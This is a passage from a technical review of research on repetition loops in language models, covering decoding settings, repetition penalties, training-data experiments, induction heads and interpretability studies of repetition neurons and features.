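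A second version of the task removed this difficulty. Each training walk followed a randomly chosen branch to the end and started over if it was wrong, so a perfect learner would give each branch a probability of 0.2. The network came close, but its small errors persisted from one visit to the next. Its most probable branch stayed the same across 80 percent of consecutive visits, and greedy decoding turned this slight preference into a loop. In the average walk, the most visited branch came up almost 12 times. The second most probable branch also stayed the same 60 percent of the time, even though greedy decoding doesn't follow it, so copying the previous choice cannot fully explain the pattern.

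This is also why the researchers call temperature a stopgap. In a variant of the harder task whose training walks also explored wrong branches, raising the temperature to 1 ended most of the looping, but the network still took 67.4 steps on average, where a perfect learner needs 24.6. It chose the right branch too rarely, and randomness only gave it more attempts. In the second version, where the errors were small, the same temperature brought the average length to 29.6 steps, almost exactly the ideal. So raising the temperature can be an adequate fix when the model has nearly learned the task. The real students seem closer to the first case, since at high temperatures they stopped looping but still wrote much longer responses than their teacher.

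### Impasses and the start of a loop

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) connects loops to moments when a model can neither solve a problem nor stop working on it. Its benchmark contains 700 problems, including long division to hundreds of digits, logic puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi. The paper distinguishes numerical loops, in which the model repeats digits for more than 500 tokens, from statement loops, in which it repeats whole sentences. At a temperature of 0.6, base and instruction-tuned models had statement loops in fewer than 3 percent of responses, while reasoning models had them in up to 45 percent.

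They report no significant link between looping and model size, which appears to contradict the AIME results. Their figures at a temperature of 0.1 suggest that the disagreement comes mostly from the numerical loops.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 31% | 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 30% | 45% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25% | 10% |
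| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 8% |

Statement loops become somewhat rarer with size in both families, while numerical loops become more common in Qwen3. The numerical count is also less trustworthy. One sample problem asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros. A model that writes one digit per token would be counted as looping even if it answered correctly. Findings in two other papers are consistent with the AIME results. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) finds fewer loops in larger models among failed attempts at AIME problems, and *LoopGuard* (2026) finds that larger models go on longer before they collapse into repetition in long texts.

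Changes that precede a statement loop are evidence of an impasse. Duan and colleagues compared 50 looping responses with 50 normal ones and found that words such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually frequent just before the repetition started. When they grouped each response's sentences by the model's internal activity, they found that looping responses began to cycle through the same few groups well before repeating a sentence word for word. A detector trained on this activity predicted 64 to 76 percent of loops, typically about 40 sentences ahead, but also raised a false alarm on 24 to 34 percent of normal responses.

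This evidence is correlational, and a hard problem could cause both the hesitation and the loop. If a model first repeats an idea in different words, token-by-token induction heads probably don't start the loop, though they could take over once a sentence recurs exactly. The concept induction heads that Feucht and colleagues described could contribute earlier, but nobody has tested this in reasoning models.

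*When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) shows that loops become harder to escape as they repeat. The paper examines models that reason at length about the quality of short stories, and 88.6 percent of their failures contained loops. In the first cycle, 23 of 29 loops still had a point at which the model could plausibly have continued differently. Several cycles later, none of 28 did. At the least certain point in the cycle, the typical probability of the top token rose from 0.39 to 0.92. Randomness in sampling is therefore most useful early in a loop. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the loop rate of one model, Qwen3-8B, from 14.5 to 4.5 percent.

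### Repetition as a fallback

Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, propose a broader explanation, that models fall back on repetition when they run out of knowledge. They asked models to list 25 facts on each of 95 topics, none of which has more than 15 correct answers. For example, they asked for 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have five. Under greedy decoding, Pythia-12B almost always gave correct answers first, then invented some, and then repeated earlier items.

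Stronger models invented more items and repeated fewer, whether their strength came from size, longer training or instruction tuning. The pattern held when Ivgi and colleagues removed the number 25 from the prompt. From the smaller to the larger Pythia models, the average number of repeated items fell from 16.4 to 9.7, and the average number of invented ones rose from 2.9 to 6.2. Higher temperatures also replaced repetitions with inventions, but they reduced the number of correct answers. Readers may not notice an invented item, though they can easily spot a repeated one.

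The order of items in a list is weaker evidence that uncertainty causes repetition than it looks. The first item can't be a repetition, and each new item gives the model another to repeat, so repetitions would tend to come late even if uncertainty played no role. Ivgi and colleagues compared the lists with randomly ordered ones, which doesn't correct for this. The comparison between models is more convincing, although it also fits a simpler explanation, that larger models have more candidate answers.

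Ivgi and colleagues also inferred uncertainty from the task rather than measuring it directly. The hypothesis predicts when a model is likely to repeat itself but doesn't explain how. Copying heads could easily be the mechanism, because if every recalled answer has a low logit, even a modest increase in an earlier item's logit could make the model repeat it. The researchers looked for regurgitated training text in these outputs as well and found none, so a lack of facts does not seem to be enough to cause regurgitation.

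### Penalties and blocking

Most programs that run language models can also discourage repetition directly. The standard repetition penalty divides the logit of every token that has already appeared by a fixed number, or multiplies it by that number if the logit is negative. Suppose the next token in a loop has a logit of 10 and the only alternative, which has not appeared yet, has a logit of 8. At a temperature of 1, the loop's token has a probability of 88 percent. A penalty of 1.1 lowers its logit to 9.1 and its probability to 75 percent. A penalty of 1.3 lowers the logit to 7.7 and the probability to 42 percent, so even greedy decoding leaves the loop.

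But the penalty stays the same however often the token has appeared. If a few more cycles had raised the original logit to 12, a penalty of 1.3 would lower it only to 9.2, and the loop would still have a 77 percent chance of continuing. Duan and colleagues applied a penalty of 1.1 to all the open models in their tests, and many of them still looped.

A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of any token already used, so it cannot overcome a repeated token's lead if that lead exceeds the fixed amount. A frequency penalty subtracts the amount again for each earlier occurrence, so it can eventually overcome any lead that levels off. But if it counts only occurrences in a recent window of text, its total is also capped. Chen and Wang conclude that neither presence penalties nor windowed frequency penalties guarantee an escape from a loop.

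Penalties strong enough to end loops also damage text that has to repeat. A table with three columns needs four vertical bars in every row. Suppose each bar is one token and starts 8 logits ahead of all the alternatives together, which makes it almost certain. A frequency penalty of 0.5 per occurrence removes that lead after 16 bars. At the start of the fifth row, the model is as likely to write something else as the required bar, and at the start of the sixth, the chance of a bar is down to 12 percent. The same happens to brackets and variable names in code.

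N-gram blocking forbids any sequence of *n* tokens from occurring twice. This prevents long verbatim loops, but if *n* is 3, a program can contain "for i in" only once, and an article can use a three-token name only once. The model can also keep repeating the same idea in different words.

Some newer methods penalise a token only if it would extend a match with earlier text, and penalise longer matches much more heavily. One widely used version, DRY ("Don't Repeat Yourself"), restarts its count of the match length at characters such as line breaks and quotation marks, partly to protect structured text. Chen and Wang show that if a loop contains such a character every few tokens, no match gets long and the penalty stays small. Loops are also most common in structured text. Under default settings, Qwen3-4B looped on none of their prose prompts and 21 percent of their structured ones, and Llama-3.1-8B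 looped on 7 and 16 percent respectively. They added a term to DRY that eliminated loops running to the length limit in five models, without reducing reasoning accuracy compared with DRY alone.

Top-p sampling doesn't penalise repetition, and its cut-off can make a loop inescapable by removing every token except the one that continues it. The same cut-off is useful in code when a variable name has to be repeated. If the correct name has a probability of 95 percent each time, sampling without a cut-off gets it right ten times in a row only 60 percent of the time, whereas top-p sampling at 0.9 always does. The cut-off affects necessary and unwanted repetition alike because the probabilities look the same in both cases.

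Adding new text can end a loop when changing the probabilities fails. When Duan and colleagues interrupted statement loops with an instruction to conclude, one 7-billion-parameter model finished its reasoning in 80 percent of cases, or 88 percent if they intervened at the early warning. Many of these loops were therefore escapable, though the resulting answers were not necessarily right. Better remedies would be valuable because loops waste computation, and *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers can provoke them for that purpose.

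### One output, several possible causes

The same repeated sentence can have different causes. The graph network could loop because it had spread its probability over branches it couldn't distinguish. A single-word chain with the same probabilities would also have looped, without any copying. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, by contrast, the model had no problem to get stuck on, and the probabilities rose simply because the text contained repetitions. The Phi-4 models looped after they had found the answer.

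Token probabilities do not identify the cause of a loop either. The probability of the repeated tokens may rise with each cycle because induction heads are copying them or because the model has learned that loops tend to continue. The cause may also change partway through, as when a model starts repeating itself because it fails to find the next step and then continues by copying. Distinguishing these cases requires measurements and interventions inside the model, such as Mahaut and Franzon's comparison of natural loops with loops induced by researchers.

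## Training experiments on repeated data and copying heads

If loops come from the training text, changing how much that text repeats itself should change how often a model loops. But training text can repeat in two ways, which have opposite effects on copying. A phrase may recur within one passage, as a person's name does in a biography, and the model can then use the earlier occurrences to predict the later ones. The same document may also appear many times during training. These copies usually don't appear side by side, so the model can benefit from the repetition only by memorising the text.

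### Repetition within a passage

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, sorted the texts in each of five datasets, including Wikipedia articles, web pages and scientific papers, by the share of two-word sequences that were duplicates within the same text. They cut each sorted dataset into six parts with equal numbers of words and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Within each dataset, the models trained on more repetitive parts wrote more repetitive text under greedy decoding. The models also amplified the repetition in their training data more than tenfold.

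Sorting text this way probably changes its subject and style as well. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues therefore kept each dataset whole and, during training, hid a random 60 percent of the repeated word sequences from the attention heads. The model still had to predict those words, but often without access to their other occurrences. In text generated by the model trained on Wikipedia, the share of duplicated four-word sequences fell from 32.6 to 2.1 percent. Hiding the same number of randomly chosen words lowered it only to 22.7 percent.

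They conclude that repetition in the data is the fundamental cause of loops, but their second experiment did not change the data. The model still had to learn the same word-to-word frequencies, so a Markov chain fitted to that text to predict each word from the previous one would have looped just as much. The model got less training in using earlier text to predict repeated words, so the result is good evidence for copying feedback.

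Looking back at earlier occurrences of a word helps prediction, though, and the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on real text rose from 22.0 to 28.3. Li and colleagues examined 300 repeated word pairs to see where an ordinary model relies on earlier occurrences. About half the repetitions served grammar, and hiding their earlier occurrences made little difference. About a quarter concerned the subject of the text, and the model's probabilities for these dropped noticeably when the earlier occurrences were hidden.

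They also suggest that chat models loop less than their base models because the data used for fine-tuning is less repetitive. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters duplicated 47.8 percent of two-word sequences. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition, reduced this to 15.1 percent. Fine-tuning on instructions built from Wikipedia text, which is almost twice as repetitive, raised it to 54.1 percent. These results fit the explanation, but the two datasets also differ in many other ways.

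### What makes induction heads form

Copying what followed a phrase earlier in the text helps a model predict the next token only if the same continuation is likely to follow again. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026) separated the frequency of repetition from its reliability. They defined frequency as the share of tokens that complete a pattern A B … A, and reliability as the chance that B then follows. They trained 60 small two-layer models on artificial text generated from the word-pair statistics of web pages, with frequency and reliability set to chosen values.

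Induction heads formed only above a boundary that their fitted formula places at

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

On the boundary, the predicted prefix-matching score of the best head is one half. To reach it, B has to follow about 37 percent of the time if 10 percent of tokens complete the pattern, and about 89 percent of the time if only 1 percent do.

Whether induction heads form depends more on reliability than on frequency. They formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, but not with the values swapped, although both texts contained the same number of repeated pairs. This makes sense because a model that copied B in the second text would be wrong nine times out of ten.

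Aoyama and colleagues found a similar dependence in natural web text. When only 30 percent of the training passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads appeared, and larger shares produced stronger heads. The timing depended on other things. They could predict it from the number of passages the model processes per update, *B*, and the length of each passage in tokens, *C*:

tokens until induction heads form ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

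With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, this comes to about 46 million tokens, which is very early in the training of any modern model. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.986 with the observed values in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

According to *Copy-Paste Language Models*, about 60 percent of the tokens in a popular training set of educational web pages appeared earlier in their context. Almost any language model trained on ordinary text will therefore learn to copy, so the presence of induction heads alone can't explain why one model loops more than another. Aoyama and colleagues did not test whether stronger heads lead to more loops.

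### Documents repeated across training

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) studied the effects of repeating documents during training in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*. They trained models at Anthropic on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiments, 90 percent of these tokens were unique and the other 10 percent came from a small subset that the model saw repeatedly. Because that share was fixed, a smaller subset was repeated more times.

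The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repetitions. Repeating 0.1 percent of the data about 100 times did the most harm to a model with 800 million parameters, which then predicted new text nearly as badly as an ordinary model with 340 million parameters. Repeating a larger subset a few times or a tiny subset very many times did little harm.

Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the model gives up general ability to make room for memorised text. Their rough figures show why training might favour that exchange. An 800-million-parameter model has an average loss of about 2.0 per token, and a model half its size about 2.2. If the larger model memorises the repeated tenth perfectly but does as badly as the smaller one on everything else, its average loss is

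0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly below 2.0, so the exchange is worthwhile. With few repetitions, there is too much text to memorise and the model sees it too few times. With very many, the text is so short that memorising it takes up little capacity. This explanation is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the network the memorised text occupied.

Repeated training data harmed copying far more than general prediction. To test copying, Hernandez and colleagues gave the models the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* 11 times in a row. When 3 percent of the training tokens were repeats, at the most harmful frequency, some models copied only as well as ordinary models a third of their size. Their general prediction was at worst equivalent to that of a model about 13 percent smaller. Prefix-matching scores fell on average to those of a model about two thirds the size, although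 one passage in the paper puts the loss at half.

The effect is easy to see in small models. A one-layer model trained normally gave the second half of "Potters" a probability above 97 percent in the last three places where the name appeared, while the model trained on repeated data gave it less than 4 percent. In a two-layer model, a simpler kind of head seemed to have replaced the induction head. Hernandez and colleagues tried to establish whether induction heads had become less active or other heads were interfering with them, but found no clear evidence either way.

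*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also finds that repetition harms models, but it describes a different curve. The penalty rises more than proportionally with the number of repetitions, and more steeply for larger models. The two results are compatible, because Hernandez and colleagues hold the repeated share of the data constant, so more repetition leaves less text to memorise, whereas the newer experiments repeat all of the model's unique text, so the amount to memorise doesn't shrink.

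Repetition within passages teaches a model to copy, but repeating documents at the wrong frequency makes it worse at copying, so it is too simple to say that repeated data causes loops. Removing duplicate documents is a sensible precaution against regurgitation, but these experiments give no reason to expect it to weaken the copying that sustains a loop.

### Training without a reward for copying

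In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) removed the training incentive to copy without changing the text. Their method, Hapax, is named after the linguistic term for a word that occurs only once. If a pair of consecutive tokens has already occurred in the passage, Hapax excludes the model's prediction of the second token from the training loss. The model can still use that token to predict later ones. In their main experiment, a one-billion-parameter model trained on 41.7 billion tokens, and Hapax excluded 31.7 percent of them from the loss.

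About a quarter of the way through training, the Hapax model correctly continued a repeated random sequence 13.3 percent of the time, compared with 93.7 percent for an ordinary model. A control model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, scored 93.5 percent, so the loss of copying came from the particular tokens that Hapax excludes. At the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy was still 66 percent below the ordinary model's. Only 1 of its 128 heads ever reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

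Hapax also gives the model an incentive to avoid copying, beyond removing the reward for it, because it excludes the positions where copying gives the right answer and keeps those where copying gives the wrong one. Six of the ten attention heads with the highest prefix-matching scores reflect this by lowering the probability of the token they should have copied, compared with two in the ordinary model. The incentive also helps explain why the Hapax model got worse at repeating natural text as training went on.

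Şahin and colleagues then tested in-context learning with five worked examples in each prompt. In some tasks the answer was in the prompt, and in others the model had to supply it from what it had learned in training.

| Task | Ordinary model | Hapax model |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the first of three words | 94.9% | 19.1% |
| Find the name of a person in a text | 72.0% | 19.9% |
| Give the past tense of a verb | 55.3% | 78.2% |
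| Name a country's capital | 29.6% | 42.3% |
| Label the sentiment of a text | 64.6% | 17.4% |
| Average of 34 tasks that require a new answer | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same 34 tasks, with the correct answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The sentiment task is one of the 34 classed as requiring a new answer, but it has so few possible labels that the right one often appears in the examples, where a model can copy it. Keeping the answer out of the examples stops a model from gaining by copying, but it also favours a model trained not to copy, because any answer copied from the examples is then wrong. Overall, the two models seem about equally good at these tasks.

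This weakens the hypothesis of Olsson and colleagues that induction heads account for most in-context learning. Using Olsson's measure, which compares a model's loss on the 500th token with its loss on the 50th, Şahin and colleagues saw the familiar sudden improvement in the ordinary model but not in the Hapax model. When they restricted the measure to tokens that a model could not predict by copying, the sudden improvement disappeared and the two models no longer differed significantly, so the original measure had mostly tracked copying.

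A model can therefore learn to supply capitals and past tenses from a few examples with much weaker copying. However, the Hapax model did badly at finding information in its prompt, and its average loss on ordinary text after 5,000 training steps was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model. Şahin and colleagues also observed less copying in text that the models wrote themselves, as expected if copying causes loops. Their main tests measure how well a model repeats a supplied passage, not how often it starts looping.

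### A separate module for copying

*Copy-Paste Language Models* goes in the other direction and makes copying easier. Next to the usual output layer, the researchers add a small module that points at earlier positions in the context. If several positions contain the same token, the module adds up the attention they receive, which gives it a probability for every token already in the passage. The model then mixes the two predictions:

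p(token) = (1 − λ) × p_ordinary(token) + λ × p_copy(token)

The network recomputes λ at every step. λ is high when the ordinary output layer puts a high probability on a special "copy" signal, and it falls if the module's attention goes to a dummy position that means there is nothing to copy. The researchers don't label any tokens as copied, so the model learns when to use the module by training on ordinary next-token prediction.

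The models with the copy module copy better than ordinary ones despite having only 4 induction heads, and the difference is largest over long distances. When a random sequence of 1,024 tokens appeared twice, an ordinary model with full attention predicted the second occurrence worse than uniform guessing would have, while the matching model with the copy module predicted it almost perfectly.

The researchers attribute the improvement to training signal. Corrections to an ordinary model pass back through its output layer, where the researchers find that more than 99 percent of the signal's size is lost. They tested this explanation on an artificial language in which each passage consists of one repeated symbol. With a vocabulary of 512,000 symbols, an ordinary model with 135 million parameters reached only 34 percent accuracy, while the version with the copy module learned the task at every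 vocabulary size. Models that read single bytes, and so have a tiny vocabulary, gained nothing from the module.

The experiments cover prediction, question answering and retrieval, but do not establish whether better copying leads to more loops. The mixing weight λ would make this easy to study because it measures how much of each prediction comes from the module.

### Penalising repetition during training

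Two older methods try to prevent loops by training against repetition directly. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, blamed the standard training objective, which raises the probability of the correct next word but doesn't specifically discourage repetition. They added a second term:

loss = −log p(correct word) − α × Σ log(1 − p(c))

The sum covers every word *c* that has already appeared in the passage, except the correct next word, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is strongest when the model is almost certain to repeat a word wrongly. With α at 1, one of these words adds 0.01 to the loss if its probability is 1 percent, and 2.3 if its probability is 90 percent.

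This version trains only on human text, which rarely loops. Welleck and colleagues therefore added a second stage of only 1,500 updates, in which the model writes its own 100-word continuations and the loss penalises words that belong to a repeated sequence. In a model trained on Wikipedia text, the share of duplicated four-word sequences under greedy decoding fell from 44.2 to 28.3 percent with the first stage and to 5.8 percent with both, compared with 0.6 percent in human text. Perplexity rose only from 25.6 to 26.7. With beam search, crowdworkers preferred the new model's text to the original's 82 percent of the time.

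The tendency to reuse words changed much less. On human text, the share of the models' top predictions that wrongly repeated a recent word fell from 35.2 to 29.3 percent. Unlikelihood training seems better at breaking up long repetitions than at reducing the reuse of recent words.

The other method, DITTO, comes from *Learning to Break the Loop*. It creates artificial training examples by repeating a sentence many times and trains the model to give the repeated words lower probabilities. This targets the self-reinforcement that the paper measured.

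Li and colleagues later compared both methods with their own on Wikipedia text. They also tested ScaleGrad, which adjusts training to favour words that have not yet appeared, and Fu and colleagues' method of merging high-inflow word pairs.

| Method | Duplicated two-word sequences | Duplicated four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.1% | 32.6% |
| DITTO | 44.2% | 28.3% |
| Merging high-inflow pairs | 41.9% | 28.4% |
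| Unlikelihood, first stage only | 36.8% | 22.9% |
| ScaleGrad | 12.5% | 4.4% |
| Hiding repeated words from attention | 9.8% | 2.1% |
| Human text | 3.6% | 0.3% |

The comparison is unfair to unlikelihood training because it leaves out the second stage, which produced most of the original improvement. The reduction from the first stage alone is close to what Welleck and colleagues reported for that stage. DITTO did surprisingly little, given that it trains on loops directly. All these results come from GPT-2 under greedy decoding, so they are weak evidence about loops in current reasoning models.

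Li and colleagues argue that these methods work because they penalise repetition in the training data. When they applied ScaleGrad only to repeated words, which were 19 percent of the total, 17.5 percent of the generated two-word sequences were duplicates, compared with 23.0 percent when they applied it to the same number of randomly chosen words. Targeting repeated words worked better, but the random version also cut repetition by half, so their explanation can't be complete.

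### Models trained on the same text

If the training text alone determined how much a model repeats itself, models trained on the same text should repeat themselves to a similar degree. Vera Zúñiga compared 17 released models, again using greedy decoding with only the last two tokens as context. The comparison started from 96 random token pairs and measured the share that ended in one token repeated forever.

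Pythia and GPT-Neo are both transformers trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text, but their results differed widely. The share was between 37 and 80 percent in four Pythia models with 70 million to a billion parameters, and at most 5 percent in three GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 2.7 billion. In the two models closest in size, it was 43 percent for Pythia with 160 million parameters and 5 percent for GPT-Neo with 125 million.

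The Pythia and GPT-Neo families differ more in whether the process stays at its destination than in where it leads. The line break was the most common destination in every Pythia model and in the two larger GPT-Neo models. In those two GPT-Neo models, more than half of the starts led there, a larger share than in some of the Pythia models. But a line break tended to produce another line break in Pythia, while in GPT-Neo it led to something else. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the text determines the destination and some unidentified property of the network determines whether the process stops there.

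This is hard to explain by data alone, but it doesn't refute the training experiments of Li and colleagues. Vera Zúñiga studied finished models and could not hold their tokenizers, training schedules or data order constant. Pythia was also the only family trained on the Pile that often ended in a single repeated token, so the contrast depends heavily on one family.

The measurement also differs greatly from ordinary use. The models had no prompt, and Vera Zúñiga notes that adding nine tokens before the input can change the result completely. With only two tokens, an induction head has almost nothing to copy, since it can at most match a token with itself. The study did not measure loops in generated text, so GPT-Neo could still loop as often as Pythia when writing a paragraph.

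A comparison of two versions of Pythia, one trained on the Pile and the other on the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed, is even less informative. The shares were 46 percent for the ordinary version and 43 percent for the deduplicated one. But the deduplicated model went through its smaller dataset about one and a half times, which restored some of the repetition. Hernandez and colleagues would also predict little effect if the original duplicates fell outside the harmful range.

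The study's test of inflow is more useful, and only one of 13 models passed it. Common words nearly always have high inflow, so Vera Zúñiga compared each model's most common destination with the 50 tokens closest to it in frequency. The typical destination ranked below the middle of its group. Before this comparison, the results seemed to support Fu and colleagues, because in 12 of the 13 models that destination was among the top tenth of tokens by inflow.

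Li and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion through training experiments. Merging only the high-inflow pairs that repeated within a passage, which make up 8.1 percent of all words, reduced loops about as much as merging all high-inflow pairs, which make up 31.1 percent. Merging the same number of high-inflow pairs at random left the model slightly more repetitive than before. High inflow therefore seems to have mattered in the original experiment mainly because many high-inflow pairs also repeat within a passage.

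## Experiments inside trained models on repetition

Vera Zúñiga divides explanations of loops into those that attribute them to the training text and those that attribute them to the trained network, usually to its copying circuits. To test these circuits, researchers measure and change a model's components while it repeats itself. The results depend on why the model is repeating itself, because a loop that arises on its own may work differently from repetition the researchers asked for.

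### Runaway repetition on request

Wang and colleagues studied requested repetition by telling five open chat models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, to repeat a token a set number of times, from 2 to 512. For requests above 8, they also supplied the first eight tokens of the answer. The models mostly produced too many copies rather than too few, and when the requested number was large, they often continued to the length limit.

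In one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they tracked the toxicity ratio, which is the induction heads' share of all the attention heads' influence on the output. Over 512 new tokens, the ratio rose sharply when the model had to repeat a token 512 times and stayed fairly low on multiple-choice questions. The model's uncertainty, measured as entropy, fell at a rate of 1.7 when the ratio was 0.65 or above, and 0.3 when it was below 0.5. They give no unit for these rates.

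These measurements confirm that copying heads are active when a model copies. But the task was to copy, so we should expect a high ratio even from a model that stops at exactly the right count. The ratio therefore doesn't show whether the heads kept the models from stopping when they should have. There is better evidence in the same study, where weakening these heads during generation greatly reduced the overshooting.

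Wang and colleagues argue that poor counting was not the models' problem, partly because the models wrote too many copies much more often than too few. But poor counting can also produce overshooting. If a model does not track how many copies it has written and gives stopping a probability of 1 in 500 after each one, it never stops under greedy decoding.

Common words and numbers also tended to set off runaway repetition, while the models often stopped too early with rare tokens. Induction heads alone don't explain this difference, because they copy whatever token followed the earlier match.

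The comparison with multiple-choice questions is hard to interpret. Measuring a head's influence requires a corrupted text, and in the copying test the corruption replaces the token the model should copy. Wang and colleagues don't describe a corresponding corruption for multiple-choice questions, where there may be nothing to copy. They acknowledge that heads identified on an artificial copying task may behave differently in natural loops.

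### The same loop with and without an example to copy

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, compared natural loops with prompt-induced loops, using pairs that produce exactly the same text. They took the first 50 characters of 16,000 sentences from the Pile and had Pythia 1.4B continue each one under greedy decoding. The model ended up repeating a sequence of two or more tokens in 82 percent of cases. On a smaller set of 1,000 sentences, the rate was 98.9 percent for the 70-million-parameter Pythia and 83.1 percent for the 6.9-billion-parameter version.

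For each natural loop, the researchers kept the text that led up to it as the natural prompt. They then wrote a matching prompt that contained only the looping sequence, twice in a row. One such sequence was "The ruthenium complexes are more efficient catalysts than the iridium complexes." These prompts always induced the loop.

The model gave tokens in natural loops high probabilities from the earliest cycles. In induced loops, the probabilities started much lower and rose steeply around the second cycle, until the difference nearly vanished. Part of the initial difference comes from how Mahaut and Franzon selected the examples. Every token in a natural loop was the one the model ranked most probable in that context. The induced version starts with the same words but leaves out the text that made them likely.

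Mahaut and Franzon then translated each attention head's output into a prediction of the next token and measured whether it favoured the token that would continue the loop or the strongest alternative. Two heads, in layers 4 and 9, supported the loop in both conditions. In natural loops, their contribution was small at first and jumped at the second cycle, when the text first contained two identical sequences to copy from. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a natural loop activates the ordinary copying behaviour after a little repetition.

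In natural loops, nearly all of the other heads supported the repetition a little, and none noticeably opposed it. In induced loops, most did almost nothing, a few supported the repetition strongly, and a few opposed it more with each cycle. The opposing heads resemble the copy-suppression head that McDougall and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small, but Mahaut and Franzon do not settle what role they play.

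They also replaced greedy decoding with top-p sampling. When the prompt contained several cycles, induced loops usually kept the same words even at high values of *p*. Natural prompts still led to repetition in many cases, but the model often repeated something else. In one example, greedy decoding repeated the download heading for a film. The loop stayed the same at values of *p* from 0.2 to 1 with the induced prompt, but with the natural prompt the output switched to a different film's heading at 0.2, and sampling from the full distribution ended the loop. Their count of repetitive outputs is generous because it includes outputs with only a single repetition.

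These differences are real but may not all reflect different mechanisms. A natural prompt contains other text, which gives the model more to write about and the heads more to attend to. Mahaut and Franzon also read the heads using a translation trained to match the model's final prediction, so it can credit a head with information that merely correlates with that prediction. They didn't switch any heads off or test whether the two shared heads are induction heads.

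Zhang and colleagues summarise a revised version of the study that describes natural loops as a fallback. According to this version, natural loops emerge early in training, while copying from examples depends on a circuit that develops later. In natural loops, attention collapses onto tokens that carry little information, such as line breaks. An induction head would instead attend to the token that should come next, so this is evidence against ordinary induction as the main source of natural loops. That evidence is weaker when the loop is made of short lines, because the line break is then part of what the model repeats.

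The conditions differed much less in the smallest Pythia model, which relied on the same two heads in both. If separate processes support natural and induced loops, they may be hard to tell apart in a very small model.

### Neurons that become active during loops

Components other than attention heads also respond to repetition. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) looked for neurons in the MLP layers whose activity rises when a loop begins. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models: Gemma-2B, Pythia-2.8B, LLaMA-3.2-3B and a Japanese model with 1.8 billion parameters. They counted a text as looping if the same ten tokens appeared three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens, and defined the loop's onset as the second appearance of that sequence.

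For each neuron *n*, they computed

Δₙ = (average activity in the 30 tokens from the onset) − (average activity in the 30 tokens before it)

and called the neurons with the largest differences repetition neurons. Only a small fraction of neurons had a large difference, and the activity of the strongest ones kept rising as the loop went on. The last layer contained more of them than any other layer, and there was a smaller concentration in the middle of the network. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the middle neurons detect repetition and the final ones make the model copy.

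A neuron could become active during a loop without helping to cause it, so the researchers took 100 new looping texts from each model and set the repetition neurons to zero from the point where the repetition began. This reduced the number of texts with loops by up to 25 percent, or 35 percent with the best settings for Gemma-2B. Switching off random neurons reduced it less. In one text, Gemma-2B was listing parts of a house as questions and got stuck on "The driveway?" With 600 repetition neurons switched off, it ended the list and continued with ordinary sentences.

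From these results, Hiraoka and Inui attribute roughly 30 percent of the repetition problem to these neurons. This estimate could be too low, because other neurons may take over when these are silenced, or too high, because silencing hundreds of neurons may disturb a loop for reasons unrelated to copying. The effect was smaller in Gemma-7B than in Gemma-2B.

Researchers also tried to create loops by adding 1 to the activity of each repetition neuron, starting at the 51st token of texts that hadn't looped. The more neurons they activated, the more texts looped. Gemma-2B didn't start repeating immediately. In one example, it finished its sentence about a kitchen sink and then copied sentences from before the intervention, which suggests that the neurons promote copying of earlier text.

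Activating random neurons also produced many loops, though fewer than activating repetition neurons. Activating 500 repetition neurons in Gemma-2B, or 800 in LLaMA-3.2-3B, raised perplexity on ordinary text above 100, which indicates a badly damaged model. Some of the new loops may therefore have come from the damage.

If induction heads drive these neurons, we might expect to find both in nearby layers. Hiraoka and Inui compared their positions in the three English models, counting a head as an induction head if more than half its attention went to earlier copies of the tokens due to come next. In Gemma-2B, repetition neurons and induction heads were most common in some of the same layers, but the largest group of induction heads was in layer 14 of 18 and the largest group of neurons was in layer 18. In Pythia and LLaMA, their positions matched poorly. Some groups of neurons in early layers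 instead matched the positions of heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token.

This comparison can't show whether induction heads drive the neurons. A head's output stays in the residual stream, so it can affect neurons many layers later. A head also doesn't necessarily affect a neuron in the same layer, or the reverse.

### Loops and harmless repetition share features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. To find more specific units, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that reconstructs a model's internal activity from a large dictionary of "features", using only a few at a time. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team (2026) used autoencoders with roughly 64,000 features per layer to study repetition loops in Qwen3-8B.

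One study collected spontaneous repetition loops and compared the features active at each repeated token's first and last occurrence. Using the same token at both positions avoids mistaking features of the word for features of the repetition. Some features became much more active around the start of a loop and stayed active, but remained near zero in ordinary responses. Suppressing these features reduced repetition in texts prone to looping, and amplifying them caused repetition in normal texts.

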